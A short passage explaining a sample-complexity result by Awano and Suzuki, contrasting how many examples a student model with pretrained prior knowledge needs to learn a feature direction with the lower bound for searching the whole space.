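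Awano and Suzuki prove that, under their assumptions, the student finds the direction after about s^(3/2) examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. With d = 10,000 and s = 100, that is on the order of 1,000 examples. They compare this with a known lower limit of about d, or 10,000, for learning such a direction from examples spread over the whole space. The comparison is unusual in having a proof about the control as well as the model. On this rough scale, 3,000 examples are enough for the student with the prior knowledge but not for one that has to search the whole space.

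Their title calls this eliciting a feature from latent knowledge, but they also stress that the student acquires the direction only through training. Both descriptions fit the proof. The scientist doesn't have to choose between them, because she already knows that pretraining supplied the smaller space and the labels supplied the direction within it.
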